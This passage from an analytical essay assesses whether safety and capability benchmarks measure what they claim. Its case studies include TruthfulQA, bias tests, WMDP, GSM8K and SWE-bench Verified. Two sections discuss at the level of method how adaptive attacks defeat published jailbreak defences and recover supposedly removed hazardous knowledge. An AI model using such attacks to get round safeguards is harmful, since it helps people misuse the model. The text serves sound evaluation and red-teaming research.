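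The relationship between safety and general ability also varies by test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents are inclined to take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between model quality and safety. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels them safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge's main score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of safe records that models labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 on their first nine models.

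These studies support the method more than any particular value. None of them repeats the original analysis with the same safety benchmarks, so the 2024 values for TruthfulQA or ETHICS may not hold for current models.

### Separating ability from size and noise

Principal components treat all variation in benchmark scores as variation in ability. If a benchmark marks answers wrong for bad formatting, some of that noise ends up in the capabilities score. Psychologists usually prefer latent-factor models, which give each test its own error term:

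scores = loadings × hidden abilities + error

A loading is the weight of a hidden ability in a particular test. Tests with convergent validity should have high loadings on the same ability.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Ryan Kearns argues that this isn't enough for language models, because larger models do better on almost everything. A factor model can then mistake size for an ability. His structured capabilities model makes each hidden ability depend partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model, and the usual measure of its size). It also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they flatten near the ceiling:

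transformed score = log((score − chance) / (1 − score))

On a test with two options, where chance is 0.5, a score of 0.75 becomes 0 and a score of 0.9 becomes about 1.4.

Kearns fitted the structured factor model to results for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant ability explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared and tended to rise with model size. The structured model split most of that variance among three abilities (41%, 36% and 14%). The third had its highest loadings on tasks that require keeping track of several steps.

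Kearns concludes that the single general ability is mostly a stand-in for size, but his own comparison suggests that the dominant factor split up because he transformed the scores. When he transformed them but left size out of the model, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. Including size did improve two statistics that balance fit against the number of parameters, but other measures of fit were slightly better without it.

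Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.156, against 1.473 for a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The model is a promising way to study what a set of benchmarks measures, but Kearns has not yet shown that it predicts better than the simpler method. The data included no safety benchmarks.

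Few screeners will have results for thousands of models, but they can still use a preliminary step from the thesis. Kearns predicted each task's scores from model size, subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained only part of the overlap. But many companies keep the size of their models secret, and if larger models really do reason better, subtracting the effect of size also removes some real ability.

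Desai and colleagues offer a test for comparing two benchmarks that have item-level results. They hide 20% of the right-or-wrong results and predict them twice, first with one ability score per model for both benchmarks and then with a separate score for each benchmark. If the separate scores predict the hidden results clearly better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. A new safety benchmark that shares one ability with a reasoning benchmark needs a closer look. Desai and colleagues caution that the method assumes each benchmark measures a single trait, which is probably not true of every benchmark.

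### Solving items with part of the input missing

An easier way to look for unintended clues is to hide the part of each item that a solver should need to answer it, then check whether the solver still beats chance. For multiple-choice questions, the solver gets only the answer options. For a reading test, it gets the question but not the passage.

The solver can be a fixed rule, such as always picking the longest option, or a small classifier trained on half the items and tested on the other half. Anyone who tries several rules should also choose the best one on the first half and test it on the second, because one of ten useless rules may score well by luck.

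Suppose a benchmark has 400 items in the second half, each with four options. Chance is 25%, and the standard error of a guesser's score is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

On four-option items, a guesser will rarely score above about 29%. If the rule of picking the longest option scores 33%, it is 3.7 standard errors above chance, and the options contain a clue to the answer. On two-option items, chance is 50% and the standard error is 2.5 points, so the rule would have to score about 55% to be distinguishable from guessing.

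The next step is to split the items into those the rule solves and those it doesn't, then score real models on each group. If a new model's advantage is mostly in the first group, the clue may explain it. The developers can also remove or rewrite the items the rule solves.

When a solver succeeds using only the options, the result is stronger evidence of an unintended clue if the solver is simple. A rule based on length uses no knowledge of the subject, but a large language model might reject an option because it is plainly false, and a truthfulness test may legitimately reward that knowledge. Failure is less informative, since a weak solver can miss a clue that a stronger model would find.

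The simplest solver sees nothing and always gives the same answer. Wang and colleagues tried this on R-Judge, where 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The benchmark's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right (precision). Always answering "unsafe" gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.690

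Giving the same answer for every record earns a higher F1 than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, the highest share of any model, but its F1 was only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, removes the constant answer's advantage by scoring it 0.5.

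### Checking the number of items

A benchmark can measure the right thing and still have too few items to detect the difference a user cares about. The user first has to decide how large that difference is. The calculation below uses the conventional 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and 80% chance of detecting a real one.

When two models answer the same items, only the items on which one is right and the other wrong help to separate them. If d is the share of such items and δ is the difference in accuracy that matters, the number of items needed is about

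n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

The number of items a benchmark needs to distinguish two models depends on δ, the difference in their accuracy, and d, the share of items that exactly one of them gets right. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, it needs about 7.85(d − δ²)/δ² items. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the items, and the reverse happens on 5%. Then d is 0.15 and δ is 0.05, and the benchmark needs about 460 items. To detect a two-point difference with the same d, it needs about 2,900. A screener can estimate d by running two existing models on the benchmark.

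If only the total scores are available, the comparison is much less sensitive:

| Number of items | Total scores only | Results for each item |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8 points | 10.4 points |
| 198 (GPQA's "Diamond" subset) | 12.8 points | 7.6 points |
| 817 (TruthfulQA) | 6.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 5,000 | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |

*Smallest difference between two models that a benchmark would detect 80% of the time. The middle column assumes that the models average 70%, and the last column that d is 0.15.*

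On a 198-item benchmark, a three-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better, even when results for each item are available. These figures assume that the items are independent. Ten questions about the same passage provide less information than ten questions about different passages, so a benchmark built from a few long documents needs more items than the formula gives.

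## Would the criteria have flagged failed safety benchmarks?

Some safety benchmarks have been in use long enough to test the checklists on. Later research cast doubt on gains reported on TruthfulQA, three tests of social bias, fixed sets of attacks, and question sets about dangerous knowledge. The question for each is whether a criterion from BetterBench or from Bean and colleagues' checklist would have identified the actual problem, using evidence that was public when the benchmark was adopted. The judgements on individual criteria are interpretations of the published rules, not scores from either team, and another assessor could disagree with some of them.

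### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is meant to measure whether a language model answers questions truthfully. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. A claim counted as true only if it was literally true of the real world, so a model asked how to defend yourself against a suspected vampire got no credit for recommending a stake.

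In the main version, the model writes its own answer, and either people or a second model rates it. The second model's ratings matched people's 90–96% of the time on answers from models it had not been trained on. Many later papers instead used a multiple-choice version with one right answer and several wrong ones.

When TruthfulQA was released, the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Scores then rose a lot. In January 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on a revised multiple-choice version.

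#### The shortcut in the answer options

The revision was a response to an analysis by Alex Turner, who showed that a test-taker could find many of the right answers without knowing the facts. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Two of the options, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, mean the same thing, and only one option can be right, so both must be wrong. On a sample of 256 questions, always picking the option least like the others would get about 73% right, compared with 22% for random guessing. GPT-4 scored about 60% when it came out.

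Models could not use the shortcut under the original scoring method. Lin, Hilton and Evans computed the probability that the model assigned to each answer separately, so the options never appeared together in the prompt. Later users put all the options in the prompt, which let models compare them.

It is less clear whether models took advantage of this. The revised version pairs each correct answer with a single incorrect one, chosen to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in format and length. Nearly all models scored higher on this version than on the old one. The authors conclude that the extra options had not been helping models, and that past results are likely valid.

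That comparison is weaker than it looks, because having two options raises the expected score from guessing to 50%. Suppose a model scores 70% on the old version and 78% on the new one. Rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1, those results become 0.62 and 0.56, so the model did slightly worse on the new version even though its raw score rose. The models' scores on the two versions also correlate closely, which is better evidence, though a shortcut that helped every model equally would not change their order.

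The revised version also has a shortcut. A classifier that did not see the questions scored 68.9% on it, and *judging by the cover* traces most of the signal to negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a word such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing the pairs that contributed most to such cues left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier did little better than chance. Fourteen open models kept nearly the same order on the smaller set (rank correlation 0.915). Some of that agreement is expected because the smaller set makes up 60% of the full one, but it still suggests that the cues did not determine which models ranked highest.

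The same work has the most direct evidence of a gain that didn't transfer to new questions. It trained classifiers to tell true answers from false ones, then tested them on new misconception questions where the false answer had the cues typical of a true one. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, got 27% right after training on the full benchmark and 45% after training on the cleaned set. Five of the nine kinds of classifier did significantly better when trained on the cleaned set. These results are a reason for caution about using TruthfulQA as training data, but they don't show that chatbots got their scores through shortcuts.

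#### The authors' defence

A LessWrong commenter made a more general complaint, that many of TruthfulQA's questions had bad labels. One of the benchmark's authors replied that the commenter had pointed to only one disputed question, that the team had started work in early 2021 and would do various things differently in 2025, and that almost all benchmarks of this kind contain some mistakes.

This is a reasonable defence of the labels. In the sample of 256 questions, 19 had answers that depended on an unstated date, such as a question about when the most recent pandemic occurred. Errors on that scale add noise but don't make a benchmark useless. It is a weaker defence of the answer options, where the problem affected most of the questions. The benchmark's publication date is not much of an excuse there either, because Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) had already shown in *Annotation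 Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a simple classifier could label about 67% of a well-known dataset correctly from half of each item.

#### What the checklists would have caught

In 2021, a screener could have read TruthfulQA's questions, answer options and paper. The benchmark would have done well on several BetterBench criteria, because the paper defines truthfulness, gives a human score, and validates its automatic judge. BetterBench also has a criterion for reporting random performance, but a score for uniform guessing is enough to satisfy it. A benchmark can therefore earn 15 points for reporting that uniform guessing scores 22%, even if guessing by comparing the answer options scores 73%. The maintenance criteria would not have helped either. TruthfulQA ranked 22nd of 24 for maintenance in 2024, but a few months later its authors rebuilt the multiple-choice version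 after reading a draft of Turner's critique.

Bean and colleagues come closer, because their checklist asks developers to control for unrelated abilities, and skill at comparing options is one of them. The TruthfulQA team says that its evaluations in 2021 and 2022 suggested models were not exploiting such tricks to any great extent, but the post does not describe those evaluations, so a screener can't give credit for them.

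In 2021, the capabilities correlation would have falsely reassured a screener. The largest models did worst, so the screener would have concluded that building a bigger model wasn't enough to raise the score. The authors now report that the most capable models often score highest, and that even models without chat training seem to improve with size. They attribute part of the change to developers training chat models to be truthful. Once every company trains its models this way, the remaining differences in score will mostly reflect what the models know.

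Bean and colleagues' item about unrelated abilities would have flagged the multiple-choice version that shows all the options. That version is a weak example of a failed benchmark, however, because nobody has shown that the shortcut accounts for much of the rise in chatbots' scores.

### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, both released in 2020, are meant to measure the stereotypes that language models pick up from their training text. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences that mention different groups. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so 50% counts as unbiased.

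StereoSet is similar, but it adds a meaningless option to each item and combines two results:

combined score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

L is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one, and S is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A model with L = 80 and S = 60 scores 64. A model with L = 95 and the same S scores 76, so better command of the language adds 12 points without any change in bias.

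Several teams developed methods for reducing bias and reported better scores on these benchmarks. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2022) compared such methods in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models* and found that the gains often came with a loss of general language ability, which made it difficult to tell whether the methods had worked. On CrowS-Pairs, for example, a model that chooses between sentences at random scores 50%, the ideal result, so damaging a model can make it look fairer.

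Faulty items have the same effect. Suppose that a share q of the pairs are so badly made that the model's preference is a coin toss, and that the model prefers the stereotype in a share r of the sound pairs. Then

measured score = (1 − q) × r + q / 2

If r is 70% and q is 40%, the benchmark reports 62%. The worse the items, the less biased every model appears.

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) audited StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two other benchmarks and found many faulty items. Some sentence pairs differed in several ways at once, some compared groups that do not form a sensible contrast, and some had spelling or grammar errors. They also found that benchmark developers often did not make clear what they were measuring. The developers of CrowS-Pairs now refer users to the audit and warn that the data may not be a good indicator of social bias.

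#### Whether the scores predict behaviour in use

Even if the sentence pairs were perfect, a model's preference between two sentences might not reflect what it writes for its users. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Bias in Language Models*. They took three standard measures of gender and occupation bias, which look at short responses, and built matching measures for longer texts in realistic use, called RUTEd ("realistic use and tangible effects") evaluations. For these, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English.

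The standard measures had no significant correlation with the realistic ones. Choosing the least biased model by the standard tests would have identified the least biased model in realistic use no more often than picking at random. The study covered few models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. It also did not test StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs themselves, so it provides evidence against their general style of test and only indirect evidence against the two benchmarks.

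#### What was visible in 2020

The sentence pairs were public, and the 2021 audit shows that a careful reader could learn a lot from them. BetterBench did not score StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, but both might have met its relevant criteria. StereoSet's paper defines a stereotype as an over-generalised belief about a group. CrowS-Pairs is open about drawing on American categories, and BetterBench asks developers to state whose values they use when norms vary between cultures.

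Bean and colleagues go further, asking for a definition precise enough to show what the items should contain and for developers to verify the quality and relevance of every item. Crowdworkers did check the CrowS-Pairs items, so a screener who only asked whether someone had checked them would have passed the benchmark on this criterion. A screener who read thirty pairs would almost certainly have found bad ones. They also ask how the benchmark relates to real applications, and preferring one sentence to another is very different from writing a story or a job reference.

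Both benchmarks count as flagged, and the case for this is stronger than for TruthfulQA because independent researchers found the faults within about a year, using little more than the published items.

### BBQ

BBQ tests question answering, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Each ambiguous question, such as the one about Maria and John at the gym, has a counterpart in which the text gives the answer. Comparing a model's answers to both versions shows whether a model that falls back on a stereotype could have read the passage correctly.

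The developers also supplied a bias score. For ambiguous questions it is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2B − 1)

where B is the share of stereotyped answers among those other than "unknown". Suppose a model gets 60% of the ambiguous questions right and gives the stereotyped answer in 80% of the rest. Its bias score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If a later version gets 95% right and still gives the stereotyped answer in 80% of the rest, its score is 0.03. The later version gives far fewer stereotyped answers to these questions, which is a real improvement, but when it does commit to an answer it is as prone to stereotypes as before. It may simply have become better at noticing that a question has no answer. In a story or a reference letter, "unknown" is not an option.

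Model developers now often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, even though it correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues describe a clearer misuse. Google DeepMind and other model developers reported, as a safety metric, results on the questions whose text states the answer. BBQ's developers had presented those questions as an ordinary reading comprehension test, for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues take this to show that a benchmark's developers can have little influence on how others use it, even when they state its intended use clearly.

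Nobody has directly shown that gains on BBQ fail to transfer. Lum and colleagues' result is relevant only by analogy, and Blodgett and colleagues' audit predates BBQ. The best-supported criticism of BBQ is that people read accuracy on it as a measure of fairness in general.

BBQ does fairly well on the checklists with respect to that complaint. The paper explains what the two kinds of question are for, which BetterBench's criterion on interpreting the score covers. The questions with a stated answer also partially control for reading ability, so BBQ partly meets Bean and colleagues' item on unrelated abilities. The criteria BBQ failed were probably technical, since it came 21st of 24 for implementation. Under the rule for past cases, BBQ is flagged for another reason. The misuse came from the people reporting the score, and neither checklist assesses them.

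### Defences scored on fixed sets of attacks

A common way to test a defence against misuse is to run a published list of attack prompts and count how many succeed. Developers present a low success rate as evidence that the defence will stop people who want to misuse the model. Many published defences had reported success rates close to zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks, which are fitted to each defence, and found that most failed.

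Anyone adopting such a test could have expected this, because defences for image classifiers had gone through the same cycle years earlier. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) overcame 13 published defences, most of which their developers had already put through some kind of adaptive evaluation.

A success rate on a fixed list of attacks can mislead even if attackers never use new ones, because real attackers can try more than once. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Bean and colleagues mention a related finding by Phuong and colleagues, who let models try tasks repeatedly and found that the best results came from outputs the models rarely produced. With only one attempt per task, the models would have seemed unable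 to do them.

Several criteria come near the problem:

- Input sensitivity (BetterBench) and known weaknesses of language models (Bean and colleagues). Both ask for reworded versions of the items. This would catch a defence that recognises only the exact wording of an attack, but rewording a prompt at random is much weaker than looking for a version that works.
- Unpublished items (Bean and colleagues). These would catch a developer who tuned a defence to the public list. But if the unpublished attacks come from the same collection, they also predate the defence.
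- Rules for users (BetterBench). Reuel and colleagues give the example of an MLCommons safety benchmark that discourages techniques which raise the score without a matching gain in safety. That describes the problem very well, but a benchmark need only state the rule to get full marks.
- User personas (BetterBench). Developers should say what kinds of people they expect to use the system being tested.

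The last of these is the most useful to a screener. The same MLCommons benchmark specifies three personas: a typical adult, an adult at risk of harm, and an adult with malicious intent who is not technically sophisticated. The third persona lets readers see that the score provides little evidence about skilled attackers. A set of attacks with no such description fails the criterion, and the omission is partly relevant to what later went wrong.

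That isn't quite enough for a flag. A developer could gain 15 points by adding one sentence saying that the test assumes unsophisticated attackers, without changing the attacks. The benchmarks failed because nobody fitted the attacks to the defence, and neither checklist has a criterion for that. Such a benchmark would still fail some other criterion. Only three of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed had a build-status badge, and almost none had standardised metadata. The verdict is therefore "flagged for another reason", and a screener's complaints would have been mostly about housekeeping.

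### Knowledge removal scored on question sets

Some developers try to make models safer by removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced WMDP, a large set of multiple-choice questions, to measure how much of this knowledge a model has and how well a method removes it. Their own removal method lowered scores close to the level of guessing while leaving most general knowledge intact. Later adaptive tests, including those in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), undid much of the reported gain.

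The test had a weakness that was visible from the start. When a model gets these questions wrong, it is hard to tell from the answers alone whether it has lost the knowledge or still has it and isn't using it here. Because a low score is the good result, the worry is that the test understates what the model knows, whereas for most benchmarks the worry is that a high score exaggerates what a model can do.

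Two items on Bean and colleagues' checklist would lead a careful screener to this point. One is to define the phenomenon and state what falls outside it, and a definition of removal would have to exclude cases where the model has the knowledge but doesn't show it. The other is to control for other influences on the score. WMDP's developers ran their own checks and found little of the knowledge left, so a screener in 2024 would have had to give them at least partial credit. Those checks were weaker than later ones, and the checklist does not specify how thorough such checks must be.

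BetterBench would have helped less. It gives credit for explaining how the concept relates to the task, and "answers questions about dangerous topics" clearly describes a test of knowledge. Claiming that the knowledge is gone requires a further inference, usually made by someone promoting a removal method.

The checklist also flags this case for another reason. This flag is closer to a real warning than the one for the fixed attack sets, because a sceptical screener could have used the checklist to limit the claim to "the model no longer answers these questions", which the later tests would not have contradicted.

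### Whether any criterion demands adaptive testing

Neither BetterBench's 46 criteria nor the 27 items on Bean and colleagues' main checklist include adaptive testing. The closest is the extra item in Bean and colleagues' appendix, about trying or suggesting ways to raise models' scores. For most benchmarks, this item is advice for people building better models, but in a test of knowledge removal, trying to raise the score means trying to recover the removed knowledge. The item is therefore the most important on the list for such a test, yet a benchmark developer can satisfy it by suggesting methods without trying them.

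There are defensible reasons for the gap. Adaptive testing has the same problems that led Reuel and colleagues not to score resistance to gaming. An attack that fits one defence may be useless against the next, so someone has to repeat the work for every defence. The result also depends on the testers' skill and time, which makes it hard to compare two defences that survived different testers. A fixed list of attacks makes comparison easier because every defence faces the same test. Reuel and colleagues see a similar trade-off in benchmarks that change over time, which resist contamination better than fixed ones but make results harder to compare.

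Adaptive testing is also partly the responsibility of whoever evaluates the defence, because a benchmark's developers can't test defences that don't exist yet. But the developers can make an adaptive test a condition for publishing a score, and a screener can check for that condition by reading the benchmark's rules.

A workable criterion might be that any benchmark claiming to measure resistance to misuse must require a test by people who know how the defence works and did not build it. The benchmark would also have to require a report of how much effort those people made, and present their result separately from the score on the fixed list. A benchmark without such rules could still be useful for catching defences that fail against old attacks, which are certainly weak, but a pass would show only that a defence can stop the attacks on the list.

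The same criterion would have helped little in the other cases. Nobody was attacking StereoSet, and its items were already flawed when it was released.

### What a successful safety benchmark would look like

A fair test of the checklists also needs a safety benchmark whose gains did show up in realistic behaviour. If that benchmark failed the same criteria as StereoSet, then flagging StereoSet would be much weaker evidence that the checklists can identify failed benchmarks.

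None of the benchmarks discussed here can serve that purpose, though two have some evidence in their favour. TruthfulQA reports that models without chat training score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that the benchmark responds to training aimed at truthfulness. Wang and colleagues reported that AgentHarm agrees with a separate test of jailbreak resistance, which is similarly encouraging. Both findings link a benchmark score to something it should be related to, but neither involves behaviour outside a test.

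A before-and-after comparison would provide better evidence. Researchers would score two versions of a model on TruthfulQA, then have raters count the false statements each makes in ordinary conversations without knowing which version they are reading. If the higher-scoring version also made fewer false statements, and this held for several pairs of models, the gain would have transferred. Lum and colleagues' work on bias shows that researchers can do something like this without access to private conversations by writing their own realistic tasks. Most benchmark papers include no comparison with a more realistic setting, though, so a screener usually has no direct evidence for or against transfer.

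## Would the criteria have flagged failed capability benchmarks?

Transfer is easier to check for mathematics and programming than for safety. Researchers can write new problems of the same kind, or ask a software project's maintainers whether they would accept a model's patch. As with the safety benchmarks, the judgements below on individual criteria are interpretations of the published rules.

### GSM8K

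GSM8K was proposed in 2021 as a way to probe the informal reasoning of language models. By June 2024, developers of the top models were reporting scores above 95%. Those models might have become good at grade-school mathematics, or they might have partly learned these particular problems.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They kept the set unpublished at first. They matched it to GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set is probably no harder.

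Of the 63 models in the main results, 17 did significantly worse on the new problems and two did significantly better, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 |
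| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

*Selected results from Zhang and colleagues.*

The leading models of 2024 kept almost all of their GSM8K gain on new problems, and several smaller models kept a large part of it. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored about six points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them.

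The result for any one model is less certain than the overall pattern, because it can depend on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL did three points better on the new problems with one prompt and six points worse with another. Changing the prompt also shrank Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop from 6.2 points to 2.3.

#### Leaked questions were only part of the cause

A model trained on GSM8K's test questions should assign an unusually high probability to their exact wording. Zhang and colleagues compared this probability with each model's drop and found a rank correlation of 0.36. Some models didn't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the wording a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability, and their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores hardly dropped.

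Zhang and colleagues suggest that slower overfitting may also have contributed, for example if developers collected training data similar to GSM8K or kept the model version that scored best on it.

#### Changing the names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 88.0% on the original 100 questions to an average of 82.1% on the new versions, while GPT-4o's barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). The paper's text describes a drop for every model, but o1-mini's score rose from 93.0% to 94.5%.

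These drops are weaker evidence than those on GSM1k. The paper's significance test treats each model's score on the original questions as exact, but a score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's drop is less than twice that. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' preferred test. The drops across many models add little evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions, which may have been slightly easier than the average version.

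Another of their experiments produced much larger drops. They added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1%, and o1-preview, the best of the group, fell to 77.4%. This result matters mainly for the broader claim about reasoning, since school problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

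#### Verdict on GSM8K

The criteria would have flagged GSM8K because it lacked the reserve of unpublished questions that Bean and colleagues ask for. Testing on fresh questions was already a known idea when GSM8K was released in 2021. Researchers had rebuilt the ImageNet test set in 2019 to look for overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues modelled their study on that work.

The flag would have been of limited use to someone comparing the best models, whose scores turned out to be accurate.

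### SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, a model gets a real code repository and a description of a reported problem, such as a bug. The model writes a patch without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some tests check the fix, and others check that the rest of the code still works. SWE-bench Verified is a screened subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released in August 2024.

OpenAI presented SWE-bench Verified as a more reliable measure of the ability to solve real software issues than the original SWE-bench, and used it to help judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks when the benchmark was released. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%.

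#### What the 2024 screening checked

Few benchmarks have been screened as carefully as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, three to a task. They rated each task from 0 to 3 on two possible problems, a description too vague to work from and tests that would reject a valid solution. The team dropped a task if any of its three reviewers gave a 2 or a 3 for either problem. Including tasks dropped for other serious complaints, the team removed 68.3% and drew the benchmark's 500 tasks from the roughly 540 that remained.

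Reviewers could also use a free-form box to report other serious problems, such as tests that are easy to game. They had no rating scale for tests that accept bad solutions, and the screening did not measure contamination. The announcement did warn that the internet text used to train models probably included the tasks, because they came from public pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

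#### What the 2026 audit found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. At least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
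- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, though the 362 unaudited tasks may contain flaws too.

Those 82 tasks matter more as models improve. At release, GPT-4o failed 334 tasks, so flawed tests could explain at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95, and flawed tests could explain most of those failures. The same tasks could therefore distinguish between models well in 2024 but badly in 2026.

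The reviewers in 2024 had a harder job than the auditors because they had to imagine which valid solutions a test might reject, while the auditors could concentrate on tasks that a strong model kept failing. The reviewers also didn't necessarily know the codebases beforehand, and a flaw that all three of them rated as minor did not disqualify a task. But they could have caught some flaws, such as the unexplained function name, by comparing the description with the test.

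#### Signs of training on the tasks

For the same audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the reference solution and 15 turns to draw out details. For the worst cases, a second model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks or their solutions. Gemini, given only one task's identifier, reproduced the exact change to a rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers.

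This is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many points exposure added to the models' scores. OpenAI does not report the share of tasks each model could recite. The best hint is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model correctly recalled an unstated requirement from the software's release notes. If exposure explained all 31, it would account for 6.2 points, plus any it added on the sound tasks. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development, which goes further than this evidence.

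#### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A patch can pass its tests and still be something nobody would want. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

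The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. The maintainers would not have merged about half the patches that passed the tests.

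The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. The models had one attempt and no feedback, which was not entirely fair, since human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and suggests that better instructions might fix many of the faults. The maintainers were lenient in one respect, because they ignored missing tests they would normally have asked for.

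A gap between two scores doesn't show that a gain failed to transfer. The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose from older models to newer ones (the newest in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5). It rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the benchmark score, but that difference is not significant at the 5% level (standard error 5.5). Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The benchmark might therefore help a buyer choose the better of two models, but a buyer who expected an 80% score to mean that 80% of patches would be usable would be disappointed.

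The study and OpenAI's audit seem to disagree about strict tests, but the two teams asked different questions. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. They were judging patches that models had written, many of which were bad anyway, whereas OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a correct solution. The maintainers' sample was also small, so the true rate could be well above one in 27.

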